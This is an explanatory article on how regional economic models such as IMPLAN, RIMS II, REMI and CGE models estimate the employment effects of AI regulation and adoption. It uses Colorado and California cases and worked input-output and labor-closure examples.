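# How reliable are regional economic models for forecasting the labor effects of AI?

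## What are regional economic models, and where are they used to forecast AI's effect on jobs?

Regional economic models are numerical descriptions of the economy of a state, county or other part of a country. Analysts use them to estimate how a new factory, tax, regulation or technology would change output, income and employment there. Bess and Ambargis (2011), in *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis*, trace the method to the national multipliers that the economist Wassily Leontief worked out in 1941 and to the first regional versions in the 1950s, including one for Utah. Since then analysts have applied the models to highways, stadiums, military bases, air pollution rules and, more recently, AI.

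In August 2025 the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise research group in Colorado, estimated that the state's new AI law would leave it with roughly 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. The law, Senate Bill 24-205, put duties on companies that build AI systems or use them for consequential decisions such as hiring, lending and medical care. The institute assumed that these duties would raise production costs by 1% in six sectors (finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services). It then used a commercial model called REMI to estimate how this increase would affect employment.

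### What the 40,000 means

The figure of 40,000 jobs is the difference between two projections from the same model. The first, which economists call the baseline, projects Colorado's economy to 2030 without the law. REMI's software labels it the "control" and lists every simulation under the control it starts from (REMI, *User's Guide*, 2020). For the second projection, the analyst changes one or more inputs (the shock), here the cost of production in six sectors.

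A forecast "loss" of jobs therefore need not mean that employment falls. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that a package of Californian privacy rules covering cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions would mean 98,000 fewer jobs in 2027, which they described as fewer new jobs. This was less than half of one percent of employment, and they assumed in their baseline that the economy would grow by nearly 4% a year. They expected the rules to add jobs in the longer run.

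Forecasts like these are conditional, such as "if costs rise by 1%, employment will be 40,000 below the baseline". An unconditional forecast states how many people will have jobs in Colorado in 2030, which requires foreseeing recessions, interest rates and everything else that moves employment. Conditional forecasts are easier in one respect, because a recession that affects both the baseline and the alternative projection mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. They are also easy to misquote. The Common Sense Institute said it chose 1% partly because data were scarce and partly to show that even a small burden could matter. Three months later, Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, left out the condition and reported that the institute "projects the law will cost Colorado 40,000 jobs".

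Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the baseline for 2030 is 3.00 million jobs and the projection with the law is 2.96 million. Colorado then passes the law and reaches 3.10 million. The forecast loss of 40,000 jobs could still be right, because Colorado might have reached 3.14 million without the law. Checking an ex ante estimate (one made before the event) therefore requires an ex post estimate (one made afterwards), which has to estimate how many jobs Colorado would have had without the law, usually from the record of similar states that did not pass one.

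The Colorado forecast can't be checked against outcomes, because the 2024 act it assumed will not take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, a few weeks before the act was due to start. The replacement has different requirements, which begin to apply to developers in January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). California's privacy agency also changed its draft rules, and the projected ten-year cost to businesses fell from $10 billion to $4.8 billion, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The 98,000 figure was for the earlier draft. The models' accuracy therefore has to be judged from other cases, in which the assumed conditions held.

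### Three families of model

An input-output model starts from a table of who buys from whom. It assumes fixed proportions, so a bakery needs twice the eggs, boxes and bakers to bake twice as many cakes. It also assumes that prices do not change and that workers are always available at the going wage. Bess and Ambargis note that many users treat the results as upper bounds for this reason. The two best-known American products are IMPLAN and RIMS II. IMPLAN began in 1972 in work with the U.S. Forest Service, and the company of the same name lists academics, governments, economic developers, corporations and consultants among its customers. RIMS II is a set of ready-made ratios from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that compiles the national accounts. According to the bureau's *Brief Description*, the Defense Department uses RIMS II to estimate how a base closing affects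 the surrounding region.

A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model represents a whole economy in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. When labor becomes more expensive relative to machinery, firms in the model use less of it, and a parameter called the elasticity of substitution sets how much less. The modeler also chooses which quantities to fix in advance and which the model solves for, a choice called the closure. If the closure fixes total employment, a policy can only move jobs between industries. BEAR, the model behind the Californian estimate, is a 50-sector CGE model run by the consultancy Berkeley Economic Advising and Research. The Centre of Policy Studies (CoPS) at Victoria University in Melbourne builds CGE models of Australia and its states, and government bodies commission studies that use them, including studies of AI adoption.

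REMI is both a company, Regional Economic Models, Inc., founded in 1980, and the common name for its main model, PI+, which grew out of a 1977 model of Massachusetts. REMI's *Model Equations* (2021) describes PI+ as a combination of input-output, general equilibrium, econometric and economic-geography methods. An input-output table tracks purchases between industries, and thousands of equations calculate wages, prices, migration and each region's share of the market, year by year. Government agencies at every level use the model, as do consultants, utilities and universities. Past studies have covered a ballpark in Boston, the restructuring of electric utilities in Wyoming and tax incentives in Michigan.

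### Counting jobs

The terms used to describe the results come from input-output analysis. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Benchmark Update of the Regional Input-Output Modeling System* (2019) illustrates them with a bakery. When a company moves to town and orders many cakes, the extra bakers are the direct effect. The bakery buys more eggs from local farms, and the extra farm work is the indirect effect. Bakers and egg farmers then spend their additional pay, perhaps in restaurants, and the extra waiters are the induced effect. The cake boxes come from outside the region, so the money spent on them supports no local jobs.

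The multiplier is the ratio of total jobs to direct jobs. The Common Sense Institute estimates that each technology job in Colorado supports 2.67 additional jobs in other industries, which gives a multiplier of 3.67. REMI (2019) instructs users to calculate the multiplier by dividing the change in total employment by the number of jobs entered as the shock.

Regional economic models define a job differently. RIMS II counts a person who works four hours a week the same as one who works forty. IMPLAN also counts positions regardless of hours, so it counts a person with two jobs twice. BEAR reports full-time equivalents of 1,900 hours a year. A clerk who works 20 hours a week all year is one job in IMPLAN and a little over half a job in BEAR, so comparing a Californian forecast from BEAR with one from IMPLAN requires adjusting for this difference.

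Job totals that cover several years can also be misread. A job-year is one job that lasts one year. In IMPLAN's example, a construction firm that employs 100 people for five years accounts for 500 job-years but only 100 workers. The Common Sense Institute's cumulative figures add up eleven years, 2026 to 2036, and its report describes the job totals as "essentially job-years". (The 40,000 is a single-year figure.) The distinction matters for data centers because building one takes far more people than running one. A site with 1,000 construction workers for two years and 100 permanent staff for the next eight would account for 2,800 job-years over the decade, but would employ only 100 people from the third year on.

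### Why a state is not a small nation

Trade, commuting and migration all cross state lines more easily than national borders. In REMI, each industry's share of a market depends on its costs relative to competitors elsewhere, so when costs rise for insurers in Colorado alone, insurers in other states take some of their business. Commuters take their pay out of the place where they earn it, so a study that covers only one county can miss much of the spending that its new jobs generate. REMI bases these flows on past commuting data. Migration in REMI depends on relative after-tax pay, the chance of finding work and the variety of goods available. A state that loses jobs then loses residents, which reduces consumer demand and government spending because both depend on population in the model. Jobs can therefore disappear while the unemployment rate barely changes.

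One state's forecast loss is therefore partly another state's gain. A single-region version of REMI leaves out that gain because it treats the home region as too small to affect the rest of the country. RIMS II has no national version, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Frequently Asked Questions* warns users against adding multipliers across regions. Unlike most state models, the multi-region national version of REMI also includes a central bank that responds to the labor market. A change in a single state is usually too small to cause such a response.

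Crenshaw and Richards then used a REMI model to extend the Colorado study's method to the whole country. They estimated that 92,000 jobs would be lost through slower AI investment by small businesses, or up to 713,000 if productivity fell by 1%. Under a nationwide rule, no neighboring state can take over the lost business, so national losses would have to come through investment, productivity or foreign competition. Evidence that relocation affects jobs in a single state therefore does not support the national estimates.

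### Where AI comes in

One of the three uses of these models is to estimate the effects of regulation, and the figures above come from this use. The analyst translates a law's requirements into higher costs or lower productivity, then runs the model. In California, official assessments of this kind accompany major regulations. Elsewhere, groups with a position on the law have done the work, as in Colorado and in Florida, where a James Madison Institute study assumed a 1% drop in productivity.

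Other forecasts estimate how employment changes when businesses adopt AI. They usually start from an exposure score, which rates how far AI could perform or assist an occupation's tasks. Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock estimated in 2023 that around 80% of workers have jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and the Common Sense Institute borrowed that estimate. An exposure score doesn't distinguish augmentation, in which the worker still does the task and produces more, from automation, in which software does the task instead, so the modeler has to decide which to assume and build that assumption into the shock.

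REMI's own demonstrations show how much can be entered as an input. Treyz runs three scenarios in *States' Role in Economic Growth*, a set of slides from the company. One raises labor productivity in retail by 10% between 2025 and 2035. Another combines a smaller need for retail workers with lower immigration, and the last raises employment in professional services and data processing. In the last scenario, the additional data-processing jobs are an input and the model estimates their effects on other industries, pay and other states, so the run cannot show whether AI will create those jobs.

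The third use, forecasting the jobs created by data centers, is the closest to the models' traditional work. A developer or state agency applies multipliers to the planned construction budget and staff, much as it would for a stadium or a car plant. Because the shock is ordinary spending, the forecast doesn't require guessing how AI will change anyone's tasks. The open questions are more mundane, such as how much of the equipment comes from inside the state and whether the developer hires as many people as promised.

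### Three ways to be wrong

Such a forecast can fail because of the model's structure, the shock or the baseline. Bess and Ambargis separate the first two for RIMS II. They say accuracy depends both on how well the model's assumptions fit the case and on whether the user has correctly specified the initial change, the industries and the region.

A model's structure, meaning its equations, closure and parameters, can determine the sign of a result. *Imperfect Markets and the Properties of Macro-Economic-Environmental Models* (Meyer and Ahlert, 2016) compares models in which wages clear the labor market with Keynesian models in which they need not. Market-clearing models always have full employment, and a policy changes the number of jobs only if it alters labor supply or, through technical progress, labor demand. In Keynesian models, every policy affects employment and unemployment. Two competent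 analysts using different kinds of model could therefore disagree about whether the same AI law would eliminate any jobs.

The analyst chooses the shock that goes into the model, so an error in the shock carries through to the forecast even if the model is sound. For example, besides the 40,000 figure, the Common Sense Institute's report gives estimates for companies that develop AI. These range from 328 jobs in 2030 to 30,359, a more than ninetyfold difference. The estimates use the same model and the same law, and differ only in the assumed damage, which ranges from a modest dip in venture capital to a broad slowdown of the technology sector.

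Baseline errors are harder to see because subtracting the baseline seems to remove them. It mostly does in an input-output model, where a million dollars of spending has the same effect whatever the rest of the economy is doing. But a percentage shock scales with the baseline. If Colorado's health sector is a tenth larger in 2030 than REMI projected, a 1% rise in its costs is also roughly a tenth larger. The baseline can also enter the shock directly, as when the institute calculated the loss of venture capital as a fraction of the GDP growth that REMI projected for the state.

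AI makes this problem harder because the baseline must include an assumption about how much AI businesses would adopt without the law or subsidy under study. BEAR's baseline holds the ratio of labor to capital constant, after adjusting both for efficiency. That is reasonable for a steady economy but doubtful for a decade in which software may take over much of office work. Suppose automation would have halved the number of insurance clerks by 2030 anyway. A law that raises insurers' costs would then eliminate far fewer clerks' jobs than the model predicts, and if the law also slowed automation, the state could end up with more clerks than it would have had without the law.

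## How does an input-output model turn spending into jobs?

An input-output model calculates how much more every industry must produce when customers spend more on one industry's products, and how many workers the extra production requires. REMI and CGE models also contain tables of what industries buy from one another, so the arithmetic matters for them too. An invented state with two industries, software and services, is enough to show how it works.

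| | Per $1 of software produced | Per $1 of services produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software bought within the state | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Services bought within the state | $0.15 | $0.10 |
| Jobs per $1 million of output | 4 | 10 |

Each column of the model's table shows what an industry buys to produce a dollar of output. For example, to produce a dollar of software, a firm buys 10 cents of software and 15 cents of services from businesses in the state. The other 75 cents goes to pay, profit, taxes and suppliers outside the state.

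### From an order to a job count

Suppose a customer in another state orders $10 million of software. The software industry needs $1 million of software and $1.5 million of services to fill the order. Those suppliers need inputs too, and so on in ever smaller rounds.

| Round | Software output ($ million) | Services output ($ million) | Jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The order itself | 10.00 | 0 | 40.0 |
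| Suppliers | 1.00 | 1.50 | 19.0 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 0.40 | 0.30 | 4.6 |
| All later rounds | 0.14 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Total | 11.54 | 1.92 | 65.4 |

Nobody has to add up the rounds by hand. Let *x* be the list of each industry's total output, *A* the first two rows of the recipe table, and *f* the final demand, which means purchases by anyone who isn't buying in order to produce something else. Industries' purchases from one another then come to *Ax*. Everything an industry produces goes either to another industry or to a final buyer, so

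*x* = *Ax* + *f*

Moving *Ax* to the left gives (*I* − *A*)*x* = *f*, where *I* is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Solving for output gives

*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ *f*

Economists call (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse. In this example it is

| | Per $1 of final demand for software | Per $1 of final demand for services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software output | 1.154 | 0.256 |
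| Services output | 0.192 | 1.154 |

The $10 million order uses only the first column. Software output rises by about $11.5 million and services output by about $1.9 million. Multiplying each increase by that sector's jobs per million dollars of output gives 46 jobs in software and 19 in services, about 65 in total. Of these, 40 are direct, so the employment multiplier is 65.4 ÷ 40, or 1.63.

An input-output model estimates jobs only at the last step. The input-output table contains only monetary values, and employment data are in a separate table that analysts link to the results through ratios such as jobs per dollar of output (Clouse, Thorvaldson and Jolley, *Impact Factors*, 2023).

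### What happens when AI halves the staff

Now suppose that AI lets software firms produce the same output with half the staff, so the industry needs 2 jobs per $1 million of output instead of 4. The recipes have not changed, so the same order still raises software output by $11.5 million and services output by $1.9 million. The order now supports 23 jobs in software and 19 in services. The total is about 42, which is 23 fewer than before, because the whole productivity gain becomes job losses.

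The multiplier rose from 1.63 to 2.12 because direct jobs fell by half, from 40 to 20, while services jobs did not fall. Each remaining software job is therefore credited with supporting more jobs elsewhere. A higher multiplier does not mean that an industry has become better for employment.

The loss of 23 jobs follows from the model's assumptions and can be found by halving 46, without the Leontief inverse. *On input-output tables* (Gretton 2013), a staff note for Australia's Productivity Commission, lists the assumptions that must hold for multipliers to be valid. They include fixed proportions, fixed prices, unlimited labor and capital, and no other restraints, such as a trade balance or government action. Together, these assumptions let analysts apply the average relationships in the table to the next dollar of output.

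The assumption of fixed proportions is the hardest to reconcile with AI. A software firm that halved its staff would probably start buying AI services, and it might drop some outside contractors whose work AI could now do. Either change would alter the firm's recipe. According to IMPLAN's *Input-Output Model Assumptions*, the recipe stays the same unless the user edits it, so an analyst has to know the change beforehand to enter it.

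Some early evidence suggests that industries' input recipes are changing. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compared American industries that used AI heavily with the rest in 2022 and 2023, after allowing for earlier trends. In the heavy users, labor contributed about 0.8 percentage points a year less to output growth, and purchased services about 1.1 points less. Only the labor result held up when they classified industries by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022. It is also hard to attribute these differences entirely to AI, since only about 5% of companies reported using it in 2022, and heavy users such as information and professional services differed from farming and construction in many other ways just after the pandemic.

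Because the model holds prices fixed, it leaves out the most obvious way for the jobs to come back, which is for lower prices to lead customers to buy more. If software firms pay out 30 cents of each dollar in wages, halving the staff at the same pay saves 15 cents, and competition might push firms to pass some of that on to customers. Customers would have to order about 55% more software to bring the total back to 65 jobs, and the model can't predict whether they would because it has no demand curve.

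Because the model assumes unlimited labor, it adds 65 jobs without taking workers from other employers. For the same reason, no other business in the model hires the 23 people whom the software firms no longer need, since every business could already hire as many workers as it wanted at the going wage. In a real labor market, some of those 23 people would find other work.

Gretton describes the Latrobe Valley in Victoria, where the state restructured and privatized its power stations in the early 1990s. Critics of the reform cited a multiplier study which found that each job lost in the industry would eliminate another 2.6 in the region. Employment fell by about 3,900, or 14%, between 1991 and 1996. It then rose by 1,200 by 2001 and by another 4,100 by 2011, which left it above its 1991 level. These figures show that a multiplier can describe the first few years of a shock but be a poor guide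 to later employment. They don't measure the reform's effect on jobs, because employment might have grown more without it.

Average coefficients also overstate hiring when a business can increase sales without adding staff in proportion. Bess and Ambargis give the example of an amusement park that builds a rollercoaster and sells more tickets without hiring many more staff. AI could make this more common. A call center that has automated its routine inquiries may be able to handle thousands more of them with no new hires, though its average number of workers per dollar of output is still well above zero.

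Treating the results as upper bounds is usually sensible for new spending, but less so for AI. Lower prices and new jobs elsewhere would make the loss smaller than 23, but canceled service contracts and reduced spending by laid-off workers would make it larger.

### Adding household spending

The example so far leaves out the effects of workers spending their pay. Type I multipliers cover only direct and indirect effects, while Type II multipliers add these induced effects. Analysts calculate Type II multipliers by treating households as one more industry, which sells labor and buys consumer goods.

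Suppose that software firms pay 30 cents of each dollar of sales in wages and service firms pay 40 cents. With the job ratios above, average pay is $75,000 in software and $40,000 in services. Suppose also that workers spend 40 cents of each dollar they earn on services within the state, and the rest goes to taxes, savings and goods from elsewhere. Adding a row and a column for households to *A* and solving again for the same order raises the total from 65 jobs to about 92, and the multiplier from 1.63 to 2.31.

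The extra 27 jobs depend heavily on how much households spend and where they spend it. The Government of British Columbia assumes in its input-output model that consumers spend an average of 95% of their disposable income. When the Bureau of Economic Analysis updated RIMS II to 2017 data, it lowered the household spending rates for every state, which reduced Type II multipliers.

AI's effect on household spending depends on who receives the money that firms save on staff. If the software firms in the example keep it as profit, wages per dollar of output halve as well, and the total falls from 92 jobs to 57. If the remaining software workers get all of it and their pay doubles, the total falls only to 68. RIMS II counts wages and the income of unincorporated business owners as household earnings, so it leaves out household spending from corporate profit. Some of that profit would reach local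 shareholders, who would spend part of it.

Bess and Ambargis recommend caution with Type II multipliers for layoffs. When a tractor factory lays off 100 people, a Type II multiplier removes all of their lost pay from local spending, although unemployment benefits would replace some of it. A Type I multiplier gives a more cautious estimate because it leaves out the change in household spending. The same reasoning applies to a forecast of AI layoffs, at least while benefits last.

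### How much of the spending stays local

The recipes in the example include only purchases within the state, and the amounts of these purchases are some of the least certain numbers in a regional model. IMPLAN calls the local share the regional purchase coefficient. It explains that a coefficient of 80% for fish means local producers meet 80% of local demand for fish and imports meet the rest. When coefficients are higher, less money leaves the region and the multiplier is larger.

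Few statistics record what businesses in one county buy from businesses in another, so modelers estimate it. RIMS II starts from the national recipes and adjusts them with location quotients:

location quotient = (industry's share of the region's earnings) ÷ (industry's share of national earnings)

If service firms account for 10% of earnings nationally but only 5% in the region, the location quotient is 0.5, and RIMS II halves the national coefficient for services. If the quotient is 1 or more, RIMS II keeps the national coefficient, on the assumption that the region has enough service firms to meet its needs.

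Businesses do not always buy locally even when they could. A region may import a product while exporting the same product, a pattern known as cross-hauling. Bess and Ambargis describe a warehouse that hires cleaners from outside its region, even though the region has many cleaning companies. RIMS II would count the contract as going to local companies, and the multiplier would be too high. If the software firms in the example buy half of their services out of state, their coefficient for services is 0.075 instead of 0.15. The total then drops from 65 jobs to 55, and jobs beyond the original 40 drop from 25 to 15.

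IMPLAN handles cross-hauling with a gravity model, which it developed with the U.S. Forest Service in 2005. According to IMPLAN's *Estimating Trade Flows*, the model predicts that two counties trade more if one supplies a lot of a product, the other demands a lot of it, and shipping between them is cheap. IMPLAN then calibrates the predictions to the average distance that goods travel, as measured by a Census Bureau survey. It treats foreign imports more crudely, assigning every county the national import share for each product.

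The method probably works better for gravel than for software, because the data on trade within the country leave out services, and shipping costs do little to predict where a business buys cloud computing or an AI subscription. These are the purchases that AI adoption is most likely to add. An analyst who knows a firm's actual suppliers can avoid the problem by entering its purchases item by item, which Bess and Ambargis call the bill-of-goods approach, but such detailed information is often hard to get.

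Surveys of local businesses are the main alternative to estimated shares, but they are expensive. The economists McKean and Spencer compared a survey-based model of Washington State with IMPLAN's model of the state and traced the differences in multipliers to differences in leakages.

### What an old table does to the results

Recipes also go out of date. National statistics offices take years to compile a detailed table, and in 2026 the BEA was still basing RIMS II on regional data from 2024 combined with national recipes from 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

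*Estimation Errors in Input-Output Tables and Prediction Errors in Computable General Equilibrium* (Hosoe, 2014) measured how errors in an estimated input-output table affect a model's predictions. Japan publishes comparable tables for 1995, 2000 and 2005, so Hosoe could estimate the 2005 table from an older one and compare the estimate with the published table. The cells of the estimated tables were off by 44% to 69% on average. Hosoe then put each table into the same computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, simulated a cut in import tariffs and a doubling of world oil prices, and compared the predicted changes in the output of 18 industries with those from the published 2005 table.

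| Table in the model | Average error, tariff cut | Average error, oil price rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 table, not updated | 52% | 70% |
| 2000 table, not updated | 33% | 44% |
| Older table updated with economy-wide totals | 29–53% | 36–66% |
| Older table updated with detailed industry data | 6–11% | 23–29% |

These are errors in the predicted change, so a 50% error means that a true fall of 2% might be predicted as 1% or 3%. The predicted direction was right for most industries. Updating with economy-wide totals alone helped little, and in one case did slightly worse than leaving the 1995 table unchanged.

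Hosoe tested a CGE model, so the percentages don't transfer directly to multipliers. The errors are also probably too low. Hosoe updated the tables with figures from the true 2005 table, which no analyst would have in practice, and therefore regards the measured errors as minimums. But detailed updating removed most of the error in the tariff case, so an old table is less of a problem if good recent data exist for each industry.

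Job ratios also go out of date, and the resulting error can go either way. Suppose software firms have halved their staff per dollar of sales, but the model still uses the old ratio of 4 jobs per $1 million. An analyst who enters a $10 million order will forecast 65 jobs when the right number is 42. An analyst who enters the 20 people the firm plans to hire for that order will forecast only 33. At the old ratio, 20 workers correspond to $5 million of sales, so the model underestimates what the firm buys from its suppliers. Studies of AI companies often start from planned headcount, so they could undercount supplier jobs.

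### What the method is good for

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) used to publish multipliers but stopped with its 2001–02 tables. In *Australian National Accounts* (2009), it explained that people mostly used them to support bids for industry assistance, and that they were likely to overstate the impact of projects significantly. The ABS still publishes the tables, and it accepts that multipliers can help show how closely an industry is tied to the rest of the economy.

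The tables do contain a good deal of information. *Input-Output Tables as Sufficient Statistics for Short-Run GDP Forecasting* (Jaraiz and Pinacho, 2026) feeds a single Austrian table into a simulation in which about 2,000 artificial workers and firms trade, set prices and go bankrupt. In five normal years, the simulation's forecasts of next year's GDP growth missed by 0.42 percentage points on average, against 0.54 for the main forecasting institutions. In the four years of the euro crisis and its aftermath, it overestimated growth each time, and over all nine years it did clearly worse than the International Monetary Fund. The simulation forecast GDP, not jobs, and it lets prices and wages change, whereas a multiplier holds them fixed.

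Multipliers are most defensible when the change in spending is modest, the money is new to the region, and workers are available to hire. Bess and Ambargis work through the example of a university near Austin, Texas, that expects 500 new students from elsewhere to pay $10 million in tuition. RIMS II estimates 240 jobs, 149 of them in education. Most larger models give a less detailed breakdown by industry. If the students already lived in Austin, part of their tuition would be money they no longer spent at other local businesses, so the analyst would have to enter a smaller figure.

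An expanding AI company fits the method in the same way. IMPLAN's *Modeling Tomorrow in Practice* describes an imaginary firm in Chattanooga that sells AI assistants to call centers and adds 120 staff. The user enters 120 jobs under "Software Publishers", and the model returns $34 million in labor income and $61.5 million in value added for Tennessee, including indirect and induced effects. These totals leave out effects on the call centers that buy the product, where any resulting job losses would occur, because standard input-output analysis traces purchases back to suppliers, not forward to customers. IMPLAN has since added a feature that follows a price change forward to customers, but it assumes they keep buying the same amount, so a call center in the model cannot respond to cheaper AI by replacing workers with it. Clouse and colleagues, two of whom work at IMPLAN, consider a CGE model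 the better fit for changes in technology.

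## How do general equilibrium models and REMI work out employment?

A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model keeps the input-output table and adds the reactions to prices that the software example left out. In *Johansen's Contribution to CGE Modelling*, Dixon and Rimmer (2010) credit the Norwegian economist Leif Johansen with the first such model, published in 1960. It divided Norway's economy into 22 industries and started from the country's 1950 input-output table. Unlike Leontief's system, it had households that chose what they liked best within their budgets and industries that minimized their costs.

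REMI has many of the same parts as general equilibrium models but handles wages and migration differently. In both, the jobs estimate depends heavily on the modeler's assumptions about the labor market.

### Production, trade and households

A firm in a CGE model follows a recipe made up of smaller recipes, which economists call a nested production function. At the top level, the firm typically combines purchased inputs with a bundle of labor and capital in fixed proportions, much as in an input-output model. Within the bundle, it can replace some labor with machinery. The usual formula for the bundle is

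*V* = [*aL*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*K*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*L* and *K* are the amounts of labor and capital, *V* is the value they add, and *a* sets the weight of labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, stays the same however much labor the firm uses. If the firm pays a wage *w* and a capital cost *r*, its cheapest mix is

*L*/*K* = [*a*/(1 − *a*) × *r*/*w*]^σ

If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 5% less labor per unit of capital when σ is 0.5, 9% less when it is 1, and 17% less when it is 2. Johansen set σ to 1, a special case called Cobb-Douglas, in which labor's share of the bundle's cost never changes.

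An input's place in the nest determines what it can replace. In a model built like Johansen's, a bank's AI subscription counts as a purchased input, which the bank needs in a fixed amount per dollar of output. A cheaper subscription would therefore not lead the bank to replace any clerks.

The models use a similar formula for trade. According to Dixon and Rimmer, Johansen treated imports as either identical to Norwegian products or not competing with them. Most later models follow the economist Paul Armington, who proposed in 1969 that buyers regard the same product from two places as similar but not identical. In these models, a Colorado household divides its insurance spending between local and out-of-state insurers, and an "Armington elasticity" sets how readily it switches between them. If Colorado insurers raise their prices by 1%, their sales relative to out-of-state rivals fall by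 about 2% when the elasticity is 2 and by almost 8% when it is 8. For a law that applies in only one state, this elasticity largely determines how much business leaves.

Households receive the wages and profits that firms pay out, and they spend or save all of that income. Meyer and Ahlert write that total savings determine investment in most CGE models. In a closed economy, a rise in consumption then lowers investment by the same amount. In the alternative they name after Johansen, investment is set first and consumption adjusts. A state can also draw on savings from elsewhere, so a state model also needs a rule for how much outside money comes in.

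The computer then searches for prices at which supply equals demand in every market. As a result, industries affect one another differently than in an input-output model, where a new order for one industry raises output in its suppliers without lowering output anywhere else. In Johansen's model, an extra unit of demand for an industry's product usually raised that industry's output by less than one unit and reduced output in most other industries, because the growing industry drew labor and capital away from them. The exceptions were industries with especially strong supply links, such as food and farming.

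### Calibration

Modelers rarely estimate all of a CGE model's parameters from data. Meyer and Ahlert describe the usual shortcut, called calibration, in which modelers assume the central elasticities and then choose the remaining parameters so that the model reproduces one year's accounts.

Suppose an industry paid $60 million to labor and $40 million to capital in the base year. To match those accounts, the weight on labor has to be 0.69 if the modeler assumes that σ is 0.5, 0.60 if σ is 1, and 0.55 if σ is 2. All three versions reproduce the base year exactly, so that fit is no evidence that the modeler chose the right elasticity. But they give the three different answers above when wages rise by 10%.

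Some modelers do estimate the parameters. Meyer and Ahlert mention the American economist Dale Jorgenson as a long-standing advocate of this approach. It requires many years of data and assumes that firms will respond to prices in the future much as they did in the past, which is a strong assumption for a technology as new as current AI.

### What the modeler fixes

Johansen's model had 86 equations and 132 variables. The equations could determine only 86 of the variables, so Johansen had to supply values for the other 46. Total employment was one of these, a choice Dixon and Rimmer describe as consistent with the model's long-run focus. The choice of which variables to supply is called the model's closure, and the part that concerns wages and employment is the labor closure.

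Johansen checked the model's results against a one-sector version simple enough to work out by hand. A similar exercise shows how much the labor closure matters. A hypothetical state has a labor force of 1 million, of whom 950,000 have jobs paying an average of $60,000. Labor receives 60% of the income from production and capital 40%. Firms sell at national prices, and their buildings and machines stay where they are. A new law then requires paperwork that lowers what any given staff can produce by 1%.

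With Cobb-Douglas production, the wage that employers are willing to pay is

*w* = 0.6 × *A* × (*K*/*L*)^0.4

where *A* is productivity, which the law has reduced by 1%. Either the wage falls, or employers cut staff so that each remaining worker has more equipment to work with.

| Labor closure | Change in wage | Change in jobs | Unemployment rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed employment, flexible wage | −1.0% | 0 | 5.0% |
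| Wage responds to unemployment | −0.8% | −4,300 | 5.4% |
| Fixed wage | 0 | −23,600 | 7.4% |
| Workers move freely between states | 0 | −23,600 | 5.0% |

The law, the firms and the production function are the same in every row. If employment is fixed, the wage falls by 1%, and employers want to keep all 950,000 workers at that wage. If the wage is fixed, employers cut staff until output per worker is back where it was. Each 1% cut in staff raises output per remaining worker by only about 0.4%, so offsetting the 1% loss takes a cut of nearly 2.5%.

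The second row assumes a wage curve, in which pay falls by about 1% when the unemployment rate rises by a tenth, say from 5% to 5.5%. Meyer and Ahlert give several reasons why wages might not fall far enough to clear the labor market. Unions may negotiate pay based on expected productivity and inflation, and employers may pay more than they have to because higher pay encourages effort and reduces turnover.

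The last row applies only to regions. When pay falls below what other states offer, people leave until pay and unemployment match the rest of the country again. The state loses as many jobs as it would with a fixed wage, but the losses leave nobody unemployed because about 24,800 people have left its labor force. If the model holds national employment fixed, those people are working elsewhere, so the same run shows a large loss for the state and none for the country.

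The best assumption about wages and migration depends partly on how long after a change the forecast applies. A fixed wage fits the first few months fairly well, since employers rarely cut pay quickly, while a flexible wage or free migration is more plausible after ten years. A 2030 forecast for a law that starts in 2027 falls between these cases, so neither assumption fits it well. Some CGE models combine the two approaches, with wages that adjust slowly at first and eventually bring employment back to the baseline.

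### Why a full-employment model can't forecast a net loss

In a model with fixed employment, net job loss is zero by assumption. It would be zero whether a law raised costs by 1% or by 20%, and even if an AI system could do every clerk's job. If AI halved the number of clerks that insurers needed, wages in the model would fall until other employers hired all the displaced clerks.

Wagner and Keohane (2010) made this point about climate policy in *No jobs in economic modeling*. Many macroeconomic models assume full employment whatever happens, so they cannot estimate how a policy changes the number of jobs. However, a full-employment model can still let people choose how much they work. If people in the example above cut their hours by 0.5% for every 1% fall in pay, total hours would fall by about 0.4%, equivalent to roughly 4,000 full-time jobs. The wage curve gave a similar figure of 4,300,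 but that was the increase in the number of people looking for work, whereas here everyone keeps their job and works about eight hours less a year.

These models do predict which industries gain and lose workers, and what happens to pay. Johansen used the Norwegian model to examine farm employment, which economists disagreed about in 1960. Growth in population, employment and capital tended to increase the number of farm workers, but technical progress reduced it by more. Because total employment was fixed, the model placed the workers who left farming in other industries.

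A reasonable argument for the assumption is that, over long periods, the number of jobs has roughly followed the number of people who want to work, despite repeated waves of new technology. Australian modeling of AI adoption that fixes the labor supply relies on the same idea. But one of the main questions about AI is whether it will break this pattern, and a model that assumes the pattern will hold can't be used to answer it. Such a model will usually show AI raising output and income because, as Meyer and Ahlert explain, higher labor productivity increases firms' demand for labor in a market-clearing model.

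### Turning lost pay into "jobs"

Readers and politicians want a jobs number, so some analysts convert the results of full-employment models into one. They divide the fall in total labor income by average annual pay. The result is often called "job-equivalents", but newspapers tend to report it as "jobs".

In the example, total pay is $57 billion. With fixed employment, it falls by 1%, or $570 million. Dividing that loss by $60,000 gives 9,500 job-equivalents, although employment in the model did not change. Under the wage curve, total pay falls by about 1.3%, which converts to 12,100 job-equivalents, nearly three times the 4,300 jobs lost in the model. The conversion matches the number of jobs lost only when wages do not fall, because then all of the lost pay comes from lost jobs.

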